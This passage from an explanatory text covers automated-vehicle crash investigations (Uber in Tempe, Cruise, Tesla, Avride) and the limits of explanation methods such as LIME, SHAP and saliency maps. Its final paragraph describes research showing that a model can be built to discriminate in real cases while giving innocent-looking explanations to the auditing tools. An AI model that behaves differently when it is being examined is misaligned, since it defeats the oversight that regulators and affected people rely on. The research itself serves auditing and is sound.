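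The published cases may also understate how often companies know what went wrong. A manufacturer that finds an embarrassing cause has a strong reason to settle before it has to disclose that cause, while one with a convincing defence has more reason to go to trial. Nobody can measure either effect from judgments alone. Official crash investigators are a useful additional source because they can publish their findings even if the companies and victims settle.

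## Crash investigations of automated vehicles

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks, so no jury heard their claim. Twenty months after the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published an account of the six seconds before impact, which remains one of the most detailed public explanations of how an automated vehicle failed.

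### How a safety investigation differs from a trial

A trial decides whether particular defendants must pay compensation or face punishment, whereas the NTSB looks for causes to recommend ways to prevent future accidents. It can therefore criticise people and organisations that nobody has sued, and in the Tempe case it criticised Arizona's transport department for weak oversight of testing. It cannot fine a company or order a recall. American law bars claimants from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual records.

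This separation gives companies less reason to withhold information, which the NTSB depends on them to provide. The Board appoints manufacturers as "parties" to an investigation. They supply engineers and data but must leave publication to the Board. In 2018 the Board removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released crash information on its own. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw.

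In *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars* (Robohub, 2016), the roboticist Alan Winfield imagines two responses to a driverless car killing a girl on a bicycle. In the first, there are no independent investigators, and the police can't read the car's data. The manufacturer investigates its own car, blames an "unexpected situation", pays the family and refuses to release the details. In the second, a public investigation branch reads the logs in a standard format, explains the fault within days and asks every other manufacturer to check for it. Winfield was too optimistic about the speed, at least judging by Tempe. A lawsuit has no equivalent to the request that other manufacturers check their cars, because it concerns only the defendant's product.

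NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, investigates whether a vehicle has a safety defect and can force a recall. For this, it needs to show that a dangerous behaviour recurs, but it may not need to know where in the software the behaviour comes from.

### What the recorders store

*Provision for investigation of incidents and accidents*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, points out that investigators need access to a system's data and the ability to interpret it. The centre has not yet written its practical guidance on how to provide either. An event recorder is a device or log that stores a vehicle's inputs, states and actions around an incident. It can supply only the data its designers chose to keep.

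Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves data when the car's speed changes suddenly or an airbag inflates. Under the long-standing American standard, it keeps data from the five seconds before the crash, including speed, accelerator position and whether the driver was braking, recorded twice a second. A rule NHTSA adopted in 2024 requires future cars to keep 20 seconds of data, recorded ten times a second. Manufacturers must also make a tool for reading the data commercially available, so investigators can read it without the company's cooperation.

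These recorders date from a time when a person was always driving. United Nations rules on automated lane-keeping later required an additional recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It records when the automated driving system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or suffered a serious failure. Investigators can use these records to determine whether the person or the software was in control when the car left its lane, but the recorder does not store what the car's sensors detected.

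Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a more ambitious device in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They want every robot and autonomous system to carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data, motor commands and the system's internal state. The recorder would also store the system's decisions and, where possible, the reasons for them.

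| Recorder | When it records | What it keeps | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crash recorder | Around a crash | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbags | How the car moved and what the driver's feet did |
| Recorder for automated driving | When control changes or the system intervenes or fails | Time-stamped events | Whether the software or the person was driving |
| Ethical black box (proposed) | Continuously | Sensor data, commands, internal states, decisions | Why the system acted as it did |

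Manufacturers' own logs often record much more than the law requires. The collision snapshot in the Benavides case was such a log, but it was in Tesla's format, and for years only Tesla had it. The main advantage of Winfield and Jirotka's proposal may be that outsiders could read the data.

Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues also planned to stage accidents to test the idea. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about. Volunteers play the woman, the witnesses and the investigators, who have to combine interviews with the robot's log. Because the organisers arranged the accident, they can check whether the investigators correctly identify what went wrong, which isn't possible with a real crash. However, a staged accident with a small robot is much easier to investigate than a crash involving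 a car that runs several large neural networks.

### Tempe, second by second

The Uber car, a modified Volvo, had far better records than an ordinary crash recorder provides. Its software logged the objects it detected, how it classified them, their predicted paths and the car's planned actions. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), used these logs to reconstruct the car's approach to the pedestrian.

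| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | Estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar (laser sensing) | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed she was stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Assumed she was either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was stationary |
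| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around her; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | – | The operator took the wheel, which switched the system off |

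The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, and was some 52 metres from her. With the strongest braking that Uber's software allowed, 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance would have been about

*v*² / 2*a* = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres,

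plus a little for the brakes to reach full force. The car didn't brake because its software expected her to stay out of its lane.

The NTSB found that whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time her classification changed, the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The software also based its predictions on likely goals assigned to each type of object. A bicycle would probably follow its lane, but an object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted it would stay where it was. Uber's designers had made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

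The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber had introduced it because false alarms were causing the car to brake hard. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the danger and the operator time to step in. If maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision when the second ended, the car was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

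Separate software modules made this account possible. One classified objects, another predicted their movement and a third planned the car's path, and each passed its result to the next in a form that engineers could read. The prediction module used the "bicycle" label shown in the log to work out where Herzberg would go. Unlike a description written afterwards, the log therefore recorded part of the cause.

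The NTSB did not establish why the learned classifier kept switching its label between vehicle, bicycle and other. It had little need to, because the surrounding rules turned those switches into a fatal error, and engineers could rewrite the rules. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. Both changes would help even if the classifier kept making mistakes.

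### What the logs could not explain about Tempe

The NTSB identified the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Video from inside the car showed that she had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and the Board concluded that her phone had distracted her. She looked up about a second before the impact.

The Board then asked why a single distracted person had been the last safeguard. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then removed the second, although people who supervise a machine that usually works are known to stop paying attention. Its managers could have checked the video for distracted operators but seldom did. The self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. The Board attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture, much as the Columbia investigators had criticised NASA's organisation.

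The investigators found this in interviews, company policies and the footage that nobody had reviewed, not in the driving software. Their recommendations therefore covered Uber's management, Arizona's testing permits and NHTSA's review of companies' safety plans.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only one convicted, although the NTSB had found contributing causes at the company and in state government. The prosecutor and the Board could reach different results without either being mistaken, because a prosecutor needs proof of a crime and the Board was looking for changes that might prevent more pedestrian deaths.

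### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In Tempe, the investigators had a fairly complete record from the company. Five years later, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, left the worst part of an accident out of its account.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

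Cruise's first public statements described the other driver's collision and the robotaxi's braking, but not the dragging. In meetings with regulators the next day, staff played a video that included the dragging but did not mention it aloud. Internet problems may have prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

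Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. They blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials and a misunderstanding of what the company owed the public. They did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. Executives had planned to show the video without explaining it, and had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision.

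The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical cause. The car's software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a collision of that kind. It had also lost track of the woman, although a side camera still showed her legs. Here too, readable intermediate results helped, because an investigator could trace the instruction to pull over back to the wrong classification. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded to a collision.

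The company paid three penalties for its incomplete account:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

In the agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors. Losing the permits was much more serious. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition, so the accident was probably only one of the reasons.

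Cruise could have reported the dragging without knowing its cause. It had the video within hours, but engineers took longer to establish that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision.

### A pressed pedal in Katy, Texas

Three cases from 2026 show how much crash investigations depend on which data investigators have and who else may see them. On 19 June, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that the driver, Michael Butler, told investigators that the car had been driving itself and that he had passed out.

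Three days later Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account on social media. He wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on 15 July, supports the main points. The driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the pedal to 100%. The speed limit was 30 mph and the road ended at a junction.

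Pedal position is one of the simplest things a car records, and here it is enough to conclude that the software did not set the speed of 73 mph. Nobody has to interpret a neural network to establish this. According to the court documents, the driver also never touched the brake, and investigators found no mechanical fault.

The reading does not show why the pedal was down. A driver might press it because he is impatient with the software or mistakes it for the brake, or he might lose consciousness with his foot on it. Elluswamy wrote that the pedal stayed down even after the crash, which fits more than one of these explanations. ABC7 Chicago reports that medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Police also found phone searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors have charged Butler with manslaughter, and the searches may matter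 more to that case than the pedal data because they suggest a reason for pressing the pedal.

*Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that Avila's family has sued both Tesla and Butler, alleging that the driver-assistance system was defectively designed. The pedal data makes that claim harder to prove but does not rule it out. In the Benavides case, the jury found Tesla partly responsible even though the driver had also been pressing the accelerator. A safety investigator can also ask whether a car following a mapped route should obey a fully pressed pedal as it approaches the end of a residential street.

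The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) goes a little further in its headline than the NTSB did, since the Board had not yet determined a probable cause. The Board appears not to have published one by early December 2026, and NHTSA is investigating the crash separately. Another fatal Tesla crash, near Spring, Texas, shows why caution is warranted. Local police said at first that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause from its preliminary report, and it eventually concluded that the owner had been driving, drunk and too fast.

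### The Avride recall

Avride runs self-driving cars in Texas, some of them for passengers who book through Uber. NHTSA opened an investigation into the company on 6 May 2026. The agency's opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. An Avride employee was in the driver's seat each time.

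NHTSA's staff learned of the crashes through the federal crash-reporting order and then watched a video of each one. Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency wrote that this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which describes the driving as an examiner might describe a learner's. This description was enough to justify an investigation, and NHTSA could write it without any data from inside the software.

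Avride recalled all 223 vehicles in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), it stated the cause as "scenario-dependent constraints" that could lead the software to make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence". This hardly explains the error, because it doesn't specify whether the software failed to detect the other car, misjudged its speed or wrongly predicted that it would give way.

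The repair is easier to understand than the explanation. Avride limited sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. It released these updates between January and March and finished installing them on 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation. The company did not identify the problem as a safety defect until 13 August, after reviewing the crashes, near misses and occasions when the operator took over. So engineers can reduce a dangerous behaviour without publishing, and perhaps without knowing, exactly what causes it.

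It is harder to judge whether the repair is complete. The recall covers sideways movements, but NHTSA was also concerned about cars failing to stop for vehicles and objects ahead. The two documents also give different numbers of incidents, with Avride referring to 21. Avride has also been adding a warning to give operators more time to react if the problem returns. The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving automated machines, listed no further step in the case as of 5 December 2026. It lists a crash that Avride reported in Austin in May, after the main updates, but gives too little detail to show whether the car was changing lanes.

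### Two cars that stopped on the motorway

The public record contains almost no explanation for two crashes in October 2025 that each killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) compares them. On 6 October, one car stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and a lorry hit it from behind. On 31 October, the other stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it.

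The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the first car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, using the place, vehicle, month and a time stamp within minutes of the time police gave. The report lists a driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph. Tesla withheld all three entries that companies may keep confidential, including the narrative and the software version.

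Electrek is strongly critical of Tesla and inferred the match itself, though the inference is fairly convincing. It suggests that the car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a known problem with Autopilot. It also accepts that the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car still. The first explanation would mean the software failed, while under the second it might have been doing roughly what it was designed to do when a driver stops responding.

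A few entries in Tesla's logs might distinguish them by showing whether the software had reported an obstacle, whether the car had warned the driver to pay attention, and whether anyone had touched the brake. Tesla's report indicates that the company holds crash recorder data and telematics, the data a car sends to its maker. NHTSA can demand both, so the redactions mainly keep the answer from the public and the families. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated on 15 October 2026, still gave no reason for either stop.

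Tesla was open about Katy, but Electrek calculates that it withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. A company may have legitimate reasons to keep some of its logs secret. But if it publishes data mainly when they suggest the driver was at fault, the published cases will make its software look better than it is. Insurers and researchers who rely on such cases should allow for this bias.

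### When one network replaces the modules

Because the software version is withheld, it is also unclear what kind of system an investigator would have to explain. Tesla has described version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, and later versions as "end-to-end", meaning that a neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands. Earlier versions had separate stages, as did Uber's software in the Tempe crash.

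In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) compare modular and end-to-end driving systems. A modular system is easier to trace and debug, but a mistake in perception passes to prediction and then to planning, and can grow on the way. In an end-to-end system, training adjusts every part for the final driving task. This can improve performance and save computing time, but engineers lose the readable intermediate results. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and explainability.

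If an end-to-end network had been driving in Tempe, the sensor recordings would still show Herzberg crossing the road, and the command log would still show that the car hardly braked. Investigators could still find that the operator was looking down and that Uber had removed the second operator. But the records might contain no label changing from "vehicle" to "bicycle", no discarded history of Herzberg's movement, no predicted path and no separate plan to steer around her. Investigators would know that the network had failed to respond to a visible pedestrian, but not which of its steps had failed. An ethical black box would not solve this by itself, because it cannot store a decision that the system never represents separately.

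Some designs preserve part of the old record. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe systems that keep separate modules but train them together, with planning as the main goal. Others produce extra readable output, such as a map of nearby road users. Such a map is useful, but investigators should ask whether the driving commands depend on it, as in Uber's software, where the planner had to use the predicted path. If a network puts a pedestrian on its map but computes steering without using the map, the map proves only that information about the pedestrian was present somewhere in the system.

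Researchers have also proposed visual explanations, including counterfactual explanations and saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Atakishiyev and colleagues list studies of both for driving, but they found no study that translated a whole driving network into a more readable model. Such a model would have been the closest replacement for the lost modules.

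Explanations in ordinary language are the easiest for a jury to follow and perhaps the easiest to trust too much. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues trained an early model to produce such explanations. Its training examples came from people who watched dashcam videos and described what the car did and why, for example that it slowed because the light had turned red. These people had not been driving and could only infer the driver's reasons from the video, so the model learned to say what a sensible observer would say.

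Kim and colleagues distinguished explanations based on the driving network's own processing from rationalisations. To encourage the first kind, they trained the model that writes the explanations to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network. This ties the explanation more closely to the driving network, but the two models can attend to the same traffic light and use it differently. After a crash, an investigator could treat the explanation as a lead and test it by running the same software on an altered scene.

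## Experiments on feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

An investigator should test any explanation that a driving system produces, as well as those from the general-purpose tools used to explain credit models, insurance models and image classifiers. Most of these tools produce either a feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, or a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Researchers have tested both for about a decade, and their experiments are a good guide to how far a court should rely on such an explanation when one side presents it as evidence.

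An invented insurance claim makes the methods easier to compare. A motor insurer uses a learned model to score claims from 0 to 1 and refuses any claim that scores above 0.5. A customer with three earlier claims reported damage to her car 60 days after the accident. The model scored her claim 0.90, so the insurer refused it. She asks whether the delay or the earlier claims counted against her.

### LIME

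*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one. The approximation only has to be accurate for inputs close to the one in dispute.

Suppose an expert wants to know why the delivery drone's obstacle detector gave a low score to an image that contained the child. The expert first divides the image into patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes thousands of copies of the image, greys out randomly chosen patches in each, and runs the detector on every copy. Finally, it fits a simple formula that adds up one number for each visible patch. It chooses the numbers so that the totals match the detector's scores as closely as possible, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Each patch's number is its attribution.

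In symbols, *f* is the detector, *g* is the simple formula, *x* is the original image, *z* is an altered copy and *z′* is the list of patches still visible in it. LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)]², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

*D* measures how far the copy is from the original, and σ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of patches in the formula so that a person can read it. The expert has to choose the patches, σ and the number of copies, and each choice can change the result.

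LIME needs only black-box access and takes little computing power. In 2016, a laptop took less than three seconds to run 5,000 altered inputs through a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that distinguished online messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It labelled 94% of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a pattern in this dataset that would not help it classify messages from elsewhere, and accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

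LIME can attribute a model's output only to the pieces of the input that the expert has defined. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. The drone's detector may have missed the child because of the grey light, and if so, patches could not explain that either.

### Shapley values and SHAP

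Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to learned models and called the result SHAP. The method starts from a baseline input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. The size of a change can depend on which features have already switched, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

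φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature *i*, *M* is the number of features, and the sum covers every set *S* of the other features. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

The refused claim has two features, the delay (A) and the earlier claims (B), so there are only two orders. The insurer's analyst chooses as a baseline a customer who reported after 3 days and had made no earlier claims. That customer scores 0.10. Changing only the delay to 60 days gives 0.40, changing only the earlier claims to three gives 0.20, and changing both gives the actual score of 0.90. The shares are

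A: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.20)] = 0.50
B: ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.40)] = 0.30.

Together they account for the entire 0.80 difference between the baseline and the claim. On this evidence, the delay was the main reason for the refusal.

Now suppose the customer's expert compares her with people whose claims the insurer usually investigates. These people typically report after 40 days and also have no earlier claims. The model and the refused claim are the same as before.

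| | Baseline of 3 days | Baseline of 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature changed | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Delay changed to 60 days (A) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Earlier claims changed to three (B) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Both changed | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of the delay | **0.50** | **0.10** |
| Share of the earlier claims | **0.30** | **0.50** |

The ranking has reversed, though neither expert has made a mistake. The customer reported much later than someone who did so promptly, but only a little later than someone who took 40 days.

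Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three desirable properties: the shares and the baseline score add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem applies only after somebody has decided what a feature's absence means, so it does not prove that SHAP is objective, though a lawyer might present it that way.

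That decision is harder when features are related. Many tools change each feature without regard to the others, which can create impossible customers, such as one with three earlier claims on a policy that began yesterday. The alternative is to average only over realistic combinations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are in real data.

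SHAP can work with black-box access and a set of reference data. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so practical versions sample them. Faster versions for particular kinds of model use the model's internals.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculate the colours of a saliency map from the gradient, the rate at which a model's score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. If *S* is the score for a class such as "person" and *I* is the image, the value of the map at row *i* and column *j* is

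*M*ᵢⱼ = the largest of |∂*S*/∂*I*ᵢⱼ| across the three colour channels.

The software runs the image forwards through the network to get the score, then works backwards once to get the gradient for every pixel. This is fast, but it requires the network's weights, so an outside regulator with black-box access can't do it.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. In the insurance claim, reducing the customer's delay from 60 days to 40 lowers her score from 0.90 to 0.80, or about 0.005 a day. If she had reported after 3 days, the model would have given her 0.20 and the insurer would have paid. Extrapolating at 0.005 a day instead predicts a score of about 0.62, at which the insurer would still have refused. An expert who relied on the gradient would have told her that the delay hardly mattered.

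A variant called Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The expert must choose the baseline, as with SHAP. Other variants average the maps of several slightly noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad), use a late layer of the network instead of the pixels (GradCAM), or discard negative values when passing gradients back through the network (guided backpropagation).

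### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a bank tells a borrower that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. She doesn't need to understand the model to use this information.

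To find such an explanation, the software searches for an altered input *x′* that gives the desired output *y′* and stays as close as possible to the real input *x*. It minimises

λ × [*f*(*x′*) − *y′*]² + *d*(*x*, *x′*),

and raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. The distance *d* adds up the change in each feature, divided by how much that feature normally varies, so that a change of £1,000 in income does not count the same as 1,000 years of age. This measure tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

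Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have to change for each student's prediction to be average. With a simple measure of distance, the search gave students meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 or −0.4. When they restricted race to the two values in the data, the explanations for black students changed their race to white, which exposed the network's bias. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

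The insurance customer can get two counterfactual explanations. The insurer would have paid if she had reported after 3 days, or if she had made no earlier claims. Each explanation is true but incomplete on its own.

Counterfactuals are less reliable for images. The smallest change that makes a network recognise a person may be a pattern too faint for anyone to see, which would help the drone's investigators very little. Wachter and colleagues accept that researchers need a better way to keep altered images realistic before anyone can rely on them as explanations.

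| Method | Access needed | What the expert has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Inputs and outputs, with many queries | Patches or features, and how close altered copies should be |
| SHAP | Inputs, outputs and reference data | Baseline, and how to treat related features |
| Saliency map | The model's weights | Variant of the gradient, and sometimes a baseline |
| Counterfactual | Inputs and outputs; some search methods use the weights | Measure of distance, and which changes to allow |

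All four also require the recorded input and the original version of the model, so an investigator who has only the logs can't use any of them.

### Whether saliency maps depend on the model

A saliency map for a photo of a bird usually highlights the bird, so it looks convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

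Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and a variant that combines it with GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without having learned anything. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels it marked as raising or lowering the score. A juror who looked only at the outline would not notice that change.

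The test now looks less decisive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that its results depend on the task. In that paper, networks were trained on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, to identify only one of them. A good map should highlight the object that determined the answer. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so it may have failed earlier partly because those images had only one thing to highlight.

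*Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the randomisation test on older image networks and on a vision transformer, a newer design. Plain gradients again changed substantially, but the paper cautions that sensitivity to the weights does not make a map faithful. The test is therefore better at ruling out a bad method than at confirming a good one. The paper also omits one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, because that score can stay high when the weights are random.

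The best of the surviving methods is also hard to identify. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares eleven attribution methods on eight image models, using five measures of quality. The methods differed clearly in how well they located the relevant object, how stable they were and how simple their explanations were, but none led on all three. LIME gave the simplest explanations but was less stable than RISE, which also works by hiding parts of the image. On another measure, the differences among the eleven methods were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.57). If a judge asks an expert for the error rate of a saliency map, the expert still has no good figure to give.

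### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. They were mostly concerned about disagreements over which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision.

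The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on four datasets, of which two were tabular, one contained news articles and one contained images. One tabular dataset concerned COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin discusses, and had only seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was worse for the news articles, which have many more features. In most comparisons, two methods put fewer than 10% of the most important words in the same position.

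On images, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP, which both assigned importance to large patches, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which assign importance to single pixels, showed essentially no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001. The agreement between LIME and SHAP is weaker support than it looks because the two methods are not independent. Lundberg and Lee had shown that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights.

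Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from industry and universities and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations differed, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and one of the gradient methods only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a particularly poor guide after an accident, because the system has done something that nobody expected.

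Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two used some measure of accuracy. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed an arbitrary method or none, comes from 12 of these 14 people. It is weak evidence about the profession, but a lawyer cross-examining an expert could still usefully ask how the expert chose the method.

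Recent research has found further sources of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) finds that, for models that detect floods in radar images, attributions from a single method can shift when the analyst changes the baseline or the way of hiding part of the image. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the method the same and changed the model. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, two models that had given the same predictions had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often disagreed between decision trees and linear models.

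These differences may not be errors in SHAP, because two models can use different evidence to reach the same result. So if the insurer has deleted the version that refused the claim, an expert can't safely explain the refusal by training a replacement that gives the same answers. Rudin made a similar criticism of ProPublica's work on COMPAS.

Researchers disagree about whether to repair attributions or replace them. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. *GRANITE* (2026) describes a way to find groups of inputs for which different explanations agree, which could help an expert see when the choice of method matters less. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue that SHAP provably lacks rigour and can mislead decision-makers, and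 they want to replace it with methods from formal logic. For evidence in court, Sarpong and Commey's proposal is probably the most immediately useful, because a judge could already require an expert to state the baseline.

### Models built to mislead

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a developer can deliberately build a model that discriminates in real cases while LIME and SHAP give it innocent-looking explanations. This works because both methods test the model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case, and the model can behave differently on those inputs than it does on real people.

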